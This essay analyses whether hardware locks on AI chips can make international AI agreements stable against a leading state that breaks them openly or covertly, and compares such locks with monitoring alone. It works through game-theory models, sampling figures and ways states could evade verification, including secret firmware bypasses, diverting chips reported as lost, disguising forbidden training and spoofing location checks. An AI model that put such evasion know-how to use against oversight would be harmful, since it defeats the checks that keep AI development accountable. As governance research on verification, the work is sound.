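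The leader would still lose something by breaking the lock openly. With its reputation wrecked, it would have to rule other countries as a tyrant, when it might have outgrown them peacefully and kept their goodwill. Patell and Guest think this could matter to the leader, but probably not enough to make its pledge credible. If they are right, reputational damage is not enough to make the lock work, and a rival must still be able to hurt the leader after the breach.

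### Leaving the locked chips behind

A leader that defects openly may not have to break any locks, because it could move its work to unlocked chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that where an agreement covers only some data centres, hardware that blocks forbidden work adds little to hardware that only reports it. An agreement that covered nearly all data-centre chips would leave the leader far fewer unlocked ones.

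A country that can manufacture its own chips could start making powerful ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would prevent this, so they expect governments to have to keep renegotiating which chips need locks. An overwhelming leader might use its AI to build factories faster, which would make the switch to unlocked chips less gradual than they expect, though nobody knows by how much.

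### When a breach pays

The model behind Aarne and Petrie's estimates can show how strong a leader must be before it gains by breaking the agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 for each of two blocs. Let W be the value of winning an AI race on the same scale. Losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0. If one bloc defects, the race restarts and ends in a catastrophe for both with probability k. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that defected first wins with probability f.

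The first defector receives W only if both sides avoid catastrophe and it then wins, so its expected gain is W × (1 − k) × f. It does better to stay in the agreement as long as

W(1 − k)f < 1

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and k = 0.1. With these values, the agreement holds as long as 1.5 × 0.9 × f < 1, so f, the first defector's chance of winning, must be below about 0.74.

The estimates of W and k are both rough. W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state that mostly wanted to keep what it had. The estimate of k starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the average future and could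 also lead to a great-power war.

They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the first defector's chance of winning if k, the risk of catastrophe, is greater than 1/W. This does not follow from their condition. A defector that is certain to win has f = 1, which reduces the condition to k > 1 − 1/W. The risk must then exceed one third when W = 1.5 and two thirds when W = 3, whereas their bound gives two thirds and one third respectively. The two formulas agree only at W = 2. When W is higher, their bound makes an agreement look safer than it is, and W is likely to be that high for a leader tempted by dominance.

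The table applies the corrected reasoning to a leader with a 0.95 chance of winning, a figure invented for illustration. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 throughout. The last column shows how likely a response that left the leader with nothing would have to be in order to deter it.

| Value of winning (W) | Highest chance of winning at which the agreement holds | Value of a breach to the leader | Probability of a ruinous response needed to deter it |
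|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.71 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2.57 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 8.55 | 0.88 |

Even on Aarne and Petrie's modest estimate of what winning is worth, this leader gains by breaking the agreement, since 1.28 is more than 1. To deter it, the rival would need a better than one-in-five chance of taking everything away from it, or better than three in five if winning is worth 3. A response that destroyed only half of what the leader stood to gain would have to be twice as likely in the first case and could not deter the leader at all in the second. Whether rivals could respond so forcefully depends on what they could still do to the leader after the warning.

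These figures also show why the tripwire argument is weak for an overwhelming leader. Fast detection shortens the first defector's head start, which keeps f close to one half between equal blocs. But this leader's f is 0.95 because it is already far ahead, and it would be about the same if the rival learned of the breach within the hour. If winning is worth 3, the agreement would fail even between equal blocs, because the limit on f is 0.37 and f would be about one half even without a head start.

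### How far to trust the model

Aarne and Petrie built their model for covert defection, where the defector benefits from the time before the other side finds out. A leader that breaks its locks openly gives up that time but can work faster and without concealment. We cannot tell from the model which effect is larger.

The blocs in the main version are also equal. Aarne and Petrie discuss inequality only for the decision to join, where they argue that a bloc with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still sign. At W = 1.5, that requires a risk of catastrophe of at least about 17 per cent, rising to about 30 per cent for a bloc with a 95 per cent chance. They suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make cooperation more attractive. By the same arithmetic, a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would want cooperation to be worth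 about 28 per cent more to it than an equal agreement.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines, so the model somewhat understates the temptation to defect. The correction is small for a leader that expects only a one-in-twenty chance of losing.

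The risk of catastrophe is the hardest input to estimate. Aarne and Petrie note that a state almost certain to win could give up part of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would lower the risk and make defection more attractive. But Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could produce a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene. Such rapid growth would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A leader with time to be careful may therefore be less far ahead than it thinks, and one whose lead is growing quickly may be taking a risk much larger than 10 per cent.

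### Locks on capability and locks on use

In the illustration, the leader reaches a 0.95 chance of winning while its chips are still locked. Whether this can happen depends on what the locks forbid. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that hardware could support. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps one state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead but assures others that it will not use AI to threaten their independence, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Chips would enforce the first with locks on capability and the second with locks on use.

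A lock on capability might cap the size of training runs or AI systems' scores on tests of dangerous abilities. It could also give each bloc a veto over new kinds of training. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader has to break such a lock *before* it has the AI system that would make it overwhelming. It must then unlock enough chips, train the system and turn its abilities into military power. The rival still has its armed forces and nuclear weapons while this happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would have to act in this period anyway, because if they could still deter the leader after it had built a superintelligent system, the system would not have given it a decisive advantage.

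This is the best reply to the objection, because the leader deciding whether to break the lock would not yet be dominant. Patell and Guest's aggressive state waits until it is dominant and then reneges. If a lock on capability works, that state would wait indefinitely, because it could become dominant only after breaking the lock. To break it, the state would have to accept the lost computing and the risk of attack while both could still hurt it, in return for an advantage it might never obtain.

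A lock on use gives no such protection. One example would be drones whose hardware let them defend territory but not attack. Patell and Guest describe related ideas for other weapons, such as a missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. The state that owned these weapons could meanwhile develop AI without limit. When it decided to remove the restrictions, it could use its most powerful systems to help remove them or to design unrestricted replacements, and it would face the penalty when it was best able to withstand it.

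Patell and Guest's pessimism about ordinary pledges applies mainly to locks on use. They ask how a state that already has a decisive advantage could promise not to exploit it, and they don't cover agreements that prevent such an advantage. They admit the boundary is partly a matter of definition. A state that has very powerful AI but verifiably cannot turn it into strategic capabilities might count as lacking a decisive advantage, or as having one and showing restraint.

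The leader has good reason to offer the weaker kind of lock. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to "vastly prefer" a sovereignty guarantee, because it lets them keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Trailing states may prefer to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. If they settle for limits on use, they may be far behind by the time somebody invents a threatening technology that the agreement's drafters did not foresee. A trailing state with nuclear weapons could still demand stricter terms then, but from a weaker position.

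AI capability can also grow despite locks meant to limit it. The easiest locks to build limit technical inputs, such as model size or the number of operations used in training. Researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same inputs. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with more computing power could devote the surplus to AI systems that do this research, and so progress faster than its rival within the rules. It could in principle approach dominance with every lock intact, and only then break them.

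Limits on what AI systems can do would be harder to evade in this way, but they require tests that a developer could not fool by making its system appear weaker than it is. Aarne and Petrie regard such tests as technically very difficult. A leader could also gain by running permitted systems on a much larger scale than its rival. A cap on each side's total data-centre computing would limit that advantage, and it would require only effective tracking of chip supplies, not locks. The rival's best protection against an open breach may therefore include a cap on the leader's total computing as well as locks on how that computing is used.

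### Uncertainty about dominance

The objection assumes that the leader knows it has become overwhelming. Patell and Guest point out that an advantage is decisive only if it reduces the expected damage from retaliation below what the leader would find unacceptable, and that against a nuclear power this requires a long list of demanding technical conditions to all hold. They cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, which concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. Even with simulations and war games, the leader might not learn whether it had found every submarine and mobile missile until it attacked.

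This doubt can change the leader's decision in the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, a leader has a 0.95 chance of winning if its advantage is real and a 0.6 chance if it has overestimated itself. On Aarne and Petrie's values for winning and catastrophe, it keeps the agreement unless it thinks the advantage is at least 40 per cent likely to be real. The result depends heavily on how much the leader values winning. If winning is worth 3 to it, even a 0.6 chance is enough for it to break the agreement, so doubt does not restrain it.

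Patell and Guest argue that the rival's doubts about the leader's future power and intentions also make a preventive war less attractive. A lock may therefore reassure a rival that is only worried about its fate, even though it would not reassure one that is certain of it. That reassurance helps to keep the peace, but it does nothing to stop a leader that later turns out to be both dominant and aggressive.

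Uncertainty may also be why the leader would agree to a lock. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He finds this most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader that expected a durable and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join, because giving its rival warning would weaken that advantage. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a lock that could stop the leader's chips.

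*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that states' incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of the gap. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of this length could be decisive if AI progress became explosive. If progress stays gradual, a rival seven months behind will soon have much the same systems, and a leader that broke its locks openly would gain little. A government could sign an agreement expecting gradual progress, then come to expect explosive progress a few years later as its own AI research accelerated. Its rival's safety would then depend on whether the locks had limited the leader's capabilities or only how it used them.

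## The case for monitoring without locks

If a leader can openly break the locks on its chips, chips that only report what they are doing might serve its rival just as well. Aarne and Petrie argue that such chips could even be safer. In a monitoring-only agreement, which they call verification-based, a state that exceeded the agreed limits or stopped reporting would expect the others to retaliate, most obviously by abandoning the limits too.

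An alternative to monitoring without locks is an agreement that enforces rules on every party's chips. A leader would probably demand locks on its rival's chips in return for accepting them on its own. If the leader then broke the agreement, the rival would have to get past the locks on its own chips before it could resume AI development in response.

### What a monitored agreement would involve

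Treaty drafters already rely more on inspection than on locks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licences built into the chips' firmware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that also relies more on inspection. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power and train AI systems only in audited clusters, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

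Some monitoring could begin without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into AI laboratories. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log the computing jobs they run, so a laboratory could give inspectors read-only access to its existing systems. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

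*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of monitoring. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, external taps on the network between chips, and external sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Monitoring is easier to start than a lock because engineers could fit some of the external devices to existing chips. But it is not yet much harder to cheat, because a state could probably circumvent all three technical layers until research on them has advanced.

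### Which side is free first

A state gains little by being the first to abandon a verification-based agreement, because the other side can abandon it just as suddenly. Aarne and Petrie concede that such an agreement looks less stable at first glance, because a state can leave it without warning.

A simple calculation shows how locks on both sides change this. Let D be the time the rival takes to notice a breach, L the time the leader takes to unlock its chips, and U the time the rival takes to unlock its own. If each side starts forbidden work once its chips are free, the leader's head start is

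D + U − L

With monitoring alone, neither side has anything to unlock, so the head start is D. If both sides have locks and take equally long to remove them, the locks delay the race, but U and L cancel out and the head start is still D.

A leader that has secretly prepared a bypass can unlock its chips almost immediately, so its head start grows to D + U, the time the rival takes to notice the breach plus the time it needs to unlock its own chips. If those take two weeks and three months, the leader's head start is about three and a half months with locks, compared with two weeks under monitoring alone. The rival could prepare a bypass too, but if both sides did so, the locks would restrain neither.

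### A bypass that only one side has

States that help design the hardware would have the best opportunity to prepare a bypass. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state could introduce subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat, and could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a software or firmware flaw that would unlock a very large number of chips at once.

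A state might not even need a flaw. If updates were voluntary and impossible to reverse, it could wait until the others had installed stricter rules and keep the old rules on its own chips. It would then be the only party able to break the new rules.

The signing process could make the imbalance worse, because a state with a working bypass can block the others from loosening their rules, or let those rules expire so that the others' chips lock down.

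Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent this in a large group, but in an agreement between two states a majority means both of them. The agreement could instead let either state extend the rules alone. That would keep the rival's chips running, but only under the old restrictions. It would also allow a state to agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the looser ones for some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove remotely which version they are running, but a state could claim that it cannot provide this proof for some chips because they were lost in transit.

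A veto over changes would cause trouble even if nobody cheated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that limits the computation used in training, anticipates adjusting its limits as algorithms improve. Under monitoring, the parties would only have to agree on new limits and check reports against them, but if the chips enforced the limits, the parties would also have to sign new firmware and install it on every chip.

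Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of a one-sided bypass could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. A leader could also evade monitoring by falsifying its reports, and work on forbidden systems while its rival held back. But the rival would be holding back only because it believed the reports, and it could resume its own work the day it learned they were false.

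### Sudden collapse

The weakness of monitoring is that every chip remains able to do forbidden work, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If the agreement failed, both sides could immediately use huge numbers of chips for the methods it had prohibited, and Aarne and Petrie expect the resulting race to be extremely rapid and dangerous. Locked chips would return to such work more slowly if technicians had to unlock each one by hand.

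The overhang grows as long as the parties keep adding chips. Gan models a pause in which both sides stop improving their AI systems while their computing power doubles every six months. In one version, a leader that broke out at the start would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead. After a year of the pause it would need 7 months, and after two years less than 4. Outsiders would see no change in the gap between the two sides' AI systems, even though the time to respond to a breach had fallen by two thirds. Gan presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates.

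Aarne and Petrie point out that a more dangerous race is less tempting to start, but the danger also weakens the threat to restart that monitoring depends on. In Gan's model, a state that discovers a breach restarts its own programme only if the strategic position it would recover is worth the extra cost and risk. Under the scenario's assumptions, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by its rival. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive. A rival might be just as reluctant to respond to a breach by the leader, but if it held a key to the leader's chips, it could at least stop signing licences without joining a race itself.

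States that did not trust each other's reports could switch their chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips had no power. States would give up much more this way, because the chips could no longer run useful AI systems either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering chips in monitored sites would let the operator cut power to a whole site from one point. The leader would still control the switch, however, so inspectors could report that it had restored power but could not stop it from doing so.

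### When delay is worth more than a quick reply

A lock can give the rival time before large-scale forbidden work begins. If the leader needs 100 days to unlock all its chips and the rival notices after 10, the rival has 90 days before they are all available, although the leader could start sooner on the chips it had already unlocked. Reports of forbidden work, by contrast, reach the rival only after that work has started.

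The better design for the rival therefore depends partly on how it would respond to a breach. If it would race, it needs its own chips free quickly, which monitoring allows. If it hopes to stop the leader with sanctions or force, the delay from a lock may be more useful.

Permission to race is worth little to a rival that is far behind. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind the leader gets about 80 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. At the same level of capability, its own research would advance at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. A rival might also lack data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Aarne and Petrie's argument is therefore strongest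 for two blocs of similar strength, and does little to address the fear of an overwhelming leader.

Even similar blocs would need very good monitoring. When Gan assumes the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring a secret breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The case for a lock would be much stronger if breaking the rules briefly could be decisive for the leader. Aarne and Petrie accept that monitoring alone would then be unstable and dangerous. But if reports arrived almost in real time, the leader would have to complete the decisive act within perhaps a few hours, which they did not consider particularly plausible in April 2025. Even then, a lock would help only if the leader could not quickly bypass it.

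The table compares the two designs, and adds a version in which only the leader's chips have locks.

| | Monitoring only | Enforced rules on both sides | Lock on the leader only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival sees | Forbidden work, or reports that stop | Signs of tampering, or nothing if the leader uses a hidden flaw | Signs of tampering, or nothing if the leader uses a hidden flaw |
| How soon | Almost at once, if the reports are honest and frequent | At the next inspection, unless the chips also report | At the next inspection, unless the chips also report |
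| How long the leader then needs | Time to do the forbidden work | Time to unlock chips and do the work; no unlocking time with a prepared bypass | Time to unlock chips and do the work; no unlocking time with a prepared bypass |
| How quickly the rival can free itself | At once | After unlocking its own chips | At once, because its chips have no lock |

An agreement could also combine the designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models shared safety test results that the parties could verify. If the other parties could also refuse licences only to chips that a state reported missing, a genuine loss would damage trust less. These limited locks would leave most computing unrestricted, so they would reduce the overhang only slightly.

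### If only the leader's chips have locks

Locking only the leader's chips removes the part of the problem that most concerned Aarne and Petrie. Even if the leader had a secret bypass, its rival would be just as free, because the rival's chips need no signature from anyone. In the earlier calculation, U is therefore zero and the leader's head start becomes D − L. With a perfect bypass, the head start is D, the same as under monitoring. If the leader needs 100 days to unlock its chips and the rival notices after 10, the head start is minus 90 days, so the rival could begin forbidden work at full scale 90 days before the leader.

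The remaining danger for the rival is that it trusts the lock too much. According to Aarne and Petrie, a mature system of enforced rules might let most AI chips go largely untracked and uninspected. If the rival accepted fewer reports because it trusted the lock, it would take longer to notice a bypass, and D could grow from days to months. The lock would have to supplement the reports to be at least as safe as monitoring alone.

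If the rival secretly resumed its own AI work, a leader with locked chips would have to unlock them, or persuade the rival to sign for them, before it could respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth keeping for both sides until about month 19 of the pause if the leader can restart at once. A one-month delay shortens that to about month 15, and a two-month delay to about month 11. Gan did not model chip locks, but the time needed to remove them would be part of this delay.

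A leader that intended to keep the agreement would still have reason to prepare a bypass for the locks as insurance against its rival. If the rival discovered these preparations, it could not easily tell them apart from a plan to defect. Reports from the rival's own chips would reduce the leader's need for this insurance, so even an agreement that locked only one side's chips would probably have to monitor both sides' chips.

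## Whether a breach would be seen and traced

A rival that holds a key would learn of an open breach within days, because licence requests would stop arriving or the leader would turn inspectors away. If the leader bypassed the locks secretly, the requests would keep coming, so to detect the breach someone would have to find the altered chips, the forbidden work or a person who knows about them.

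The risk of discovery alone may not be enough to make a leading state defect openly. If inspectors catch it halfway through a covert bypass, it can continue openly, with whatever it gained in secret and a somewhat worse reputation. The need for secrecy has to hamper the project before it is discovered, for example by leaving the state with chips it dares not use or engineers it cannot recruit. For the tripwire to work, inspection has to keep any hidden project too small or too slow to be worthwhile, so that a leader that still wanted to defect would have to do it where the rival could see.

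*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest check, because a violator will go where it is least likely to be caught. This is only a rule of thumb, since a state could also combine small violations in several places. By this rule, even excellent seals are of little use to a rival that has no idea what the chips are computing.

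### Records, seals and cameras

Inspectors can examine a chip only if they know it exists and where it is. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of chips, owners and sites. Inspectors would pick chips from it at random, then visit to confirm that the registered owner still has them and that nobody has tampered with them. New chips are fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Millions of older chips are harder to trace. Inspectors who find the locks on registered chips intact also learn nothing about secret or older chips that never carried a lock.

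A seal can show that somebody opened an enclosure, but only once an inspector checks it. Cameras can cover the time between inspections. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned to show people handling the machines but not what the machines compute. Data centres already have security cameras, so the main change for operators would be letting foreign monitors watch.

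Technicians would probably switch a chip off before altering it. Aarne and Petrie propose that each device keep a log of when it has power, and that the operator explain any gaps. An honest operator's logs would have gaps too, because chips fail and need maintenance. The log comes from the suspect device itself, so a leader that had defeated the device's security might be able to rewrite it. Inspectors could compare the log with camera footage and with the rival's own file of licence requests, which the leader cannot edit. That file would not show short gaps, since a chip with a week's licence can be off for days without missing a renewal.

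Location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to messages from servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the method as relatively imprecise and two to four years from use. A location check could show that a chip had gone abroad, but it would not detect a chip that the leader altered in its usual rack, and it might not detect a move across town. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make other equipment answer in the chip's place.

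States have accepted close physical surveillance before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking that no departing truck carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could likewise see chips leave, but chips under a lock agreement are supposed to stay inside, and the leader would alter them there, out of the inspectors' sight.

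### What random sampling can catch

Aarne and Petrie give a figure for how well sampling would work at the factory. They propose that inspectors take about one in every 1,000 finished devices for extensive testing. Testers would check that the device behaves as it should and disables itself when someone tampers with it, and would photograph the chip in fine detail to compare it with the approved design. If the leader slips n altered devices into production, and each device has a probability p of selection, the chance that testers receive at least one altered device is

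1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie mislabel this expression in a footnote as the chance that *none* is sampled, which is actually (1 − p)ⁿ. Their result, a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000, is correct.

The formula's main assumption is that testers recognise an altered device when they examine one. If they recognise it only with probability r, the formula should use p × r instead of p, the chance of selection. The table shows the chance of catching at least one altered device when testers examine one device in 1,000.

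| Altered devices | Testers always recognise one | Testers recognise half | Testers recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

The last column is plausible, because Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled devices. It would apply if testers imaged one in ten of those devices and only imaging could reveal the alteration. Comparing devices with the approved design would never reveal a flaw in the design itself, however many the testers examined, because every device would have the flaw and still match.

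The formula also assumes that the leader cannot steer altered devices away from the testers. Aarne and Petrie would have someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and would send chips to test sites at random. They would also distribute finished devices randomly among customers, so that nobody could count on buying an altered batch. Random distribution to customers would do little to protect a lock on the leader's chips, because all the customers might be within reach of the leader's government.

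The same reasoning applies to chips already in data centres. Suppose the leader has a million locked chips and inspectors always recognise an altered one. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to examine about 300 chips if the leader had altered 10,000, about 3,000 if it had altered 1,000, and about 30,000 if it had altered 100. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a forbidden training run at the frontier, which needs thousands of chips, but a poor defence against misuse of an existing model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a few chips could be enough.

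Sampling is also unlikely to reveal a bypass while engineers are still developing it. They could experiment on a few dozen chips for years while inspectors found nothing wrong with the rest. Detection would become likely only once the leader began to unlock its fleet, and it would help the rival only if inspectors visited before the leader had finished.

### Tampering that leaves no mark

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible, but it includes seals, packaging and video surveillance in that category, so the rating is largely a judgement that inspectors could tell whether somebody had opened an enclosure. It considers existing chips likely insecure against the most capable states and expects better ones to take at least two years.

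*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, is more pessimistic about security features built into chips. It calls their problems "severe" and "unsolved", and mostly cites past failures as evidence. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Phones have a better record, since publicly known methods now unlock only iPhones whose software is several years out of date.

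These assessments are compatible, because an enclosure can be good at showing that somebody opened it even if the chip inside is easy to subvert without opening anything. This is a problem for the tripwire, since a leading state that used a software flaw would leave every seal intact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore calls for the mechanism that restricts a chip to approved system software to reveal digital as well as physical tampering.

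If it does not, the rival needs evidence of what the chips are doing. The leader would declare its computing jobs, and external sensors would measure the chips' power use. Hidden work should make the declared jobs look oddly slow or the power use oddly high. Inspectors could also use a data centre that both sides trusted to rerun random segments of a declared training run and check whether the results roughly match. Neither method depends on how the leader defeated the lock.

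Both methods have margins of error that could hide a small violation. A state could also disguise its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a government could easily tolerate training a model 20 per cent more slowly if this made the training look like ordinary use.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would use special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. The forecast is conservative because it deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as developers being able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Even so, a lock installed in the next few years would lack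 such verification, its most important backup.

### People who would know

Intelligence agencies can look for a bypass without the leading state's permission. Harack and colleagues think agencies can learn the general scale and makeup of another state's AI effort, such as its investments in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what that state computes. Satellites can show a data centre under construction, though analysts may struggle to tell whether it is for AI.

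Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to learn more by watching people. An agency might notice that several AI researchers had changed their habits in ways that suggested a secret project, or that a company looked like a front. Nuclear inspectors have depended on such help. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

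Employees might also report a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the contributors that developers listed for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and their lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres. Bypassing the locks might involve fewer people than building a new model, but some would have to find a flaw and others might have to handle chips. One specialist in chip manufacturing said many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because several layers of managers have to approve it.

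A careful government would breach the locks with a small, vetted team that it kept under surveillance. Inspectors could make this harder by regularly meeting employees in person, so that the state could not quietly cut off anyone who wanted to talk. They could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. But it is hard to convince other governments with an informer's tip, because they may suspect the rival of inventing it. A tip is most useful when inspectors can use it to choose which chips to examine.

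### Whose breach it was

Finding an altered chip does not establish who altered it. The registry at least records who controls the chip, and Aarne and Petrie consider that information essential to any retaliation. But responsibility may still be unclear if a cloud company owns the chip, a customer ran the forbidden job, and the government denies all knowledge.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should normally discover such a violation before foreign inspectors do, so if it says nothing, it is probably complicit. Reporting a violation is weaker evidence of innocence, because a government could report a company that had acted on its instructions. The parties could avoid much of the dispute over complicity by making each government answerable for every registered chip on its territory, whoever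 owned it.

If the rival built the enclosures for the leader's chips, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, the leader could also blame a broken seal on bad workmanship or sabotage. Inspectors would need records of each enclosure's condition on arrival to judge such a claim.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a "missing chips problem", in which a state diverts chips to a secret project and reports them lost. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a million locked chips and observers expect 0.5 per cent to go missing each year. The leader could report 5,000 losses a year without looking suspicious, and if half of those reports were false, it would have 2,500 chips to use in secret. If observers expected only 0.01 per cent to go missing, it could report only 100 losses a year without looking suspicious.

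Reducing ordinary losses therefore improves attribution. For example, Aarne and Petrie would require operators to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Recovering a lost chip is much harder, because from a distance it looks like any other computer and has no notable physical attribute to help a search team find it.

If the rival refuses licences for chips reported lost, the leader has to defeat their locks before it can compute with them. But even locked chips would help the leader's engineers learn how to defeat the locks, because they could take the chips apart without an inspector ever asking to see them.

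### How much proof is enough

Governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept, however good the instruments are. Daley illustrates this with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but none had shown that three inspections were enough or that seven were necessary. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

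Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians use real uncertainty. A state could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed the conditions under which this would work best, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not choose a standard on scientific grounds alone.

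The sampling figures could lead to a similar dispute. If the leader altered 1,000 chips, one senator could say that inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and another that the leader has a 37 per cent chance of getting away with it. They would agree on the arithmetic but might still vote differently on the treaty.

More inspection would reduce the doubt but also reveal more to the inspectors. Daley takes this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which states can watch from outside, with biotechnology plants, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons and inspectors may see trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are large and need a lot of power, but companies,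 spies and armed forces may all use the same machines. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between inspection and secrecy the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Evidence about locks reveals fairly little about the leader's work, since a seal shows whether somebody opened an enclosure but nothing about the model inside. But if each licence covers a set amount of computation, the rival could estimate from the licence requests roughly how much computing the leader uses, and when. Daley warns that an adversary could use such data to infer the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and could keep it until better AI systems were able to extract more. Evidence about the work itself would reveal even more, but the rival would need it to detect a bypass that left no mark.

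In Daley's account, these difficulties make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country cite as a reason to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better data analysis can add to the problem, because software that finds violations can also find secrets.

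Daley proposes to slow this cycle by designing monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it can be achieved against a hostile state. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test possible ways of cheating against criteria agreed in advance. The panel would publish its conclusions and its range of uncertainty but not its methods, to make it harder for opponents to start a new technical controversy whenever a deal was close.

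### When the evidence is ambiguous

A tripwire should be unmistakable, but the first sign of a covert bypass would more likely be a damaged seal, an unexplained day without power or an unusually long list of lost chips. Honest operators produce such signs too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors find a sign of this kind in 10 per cent of years when the leader is honest and 60 per cent of years when it is cheating. After such a find, an official who had thought cheating 5 per cent likely should raise that to 24 per cent, while a colleague who had started at 30 per cent should go to 72 per cent. The second official might want to respond at once, which would be dangerous if the alarm were false.

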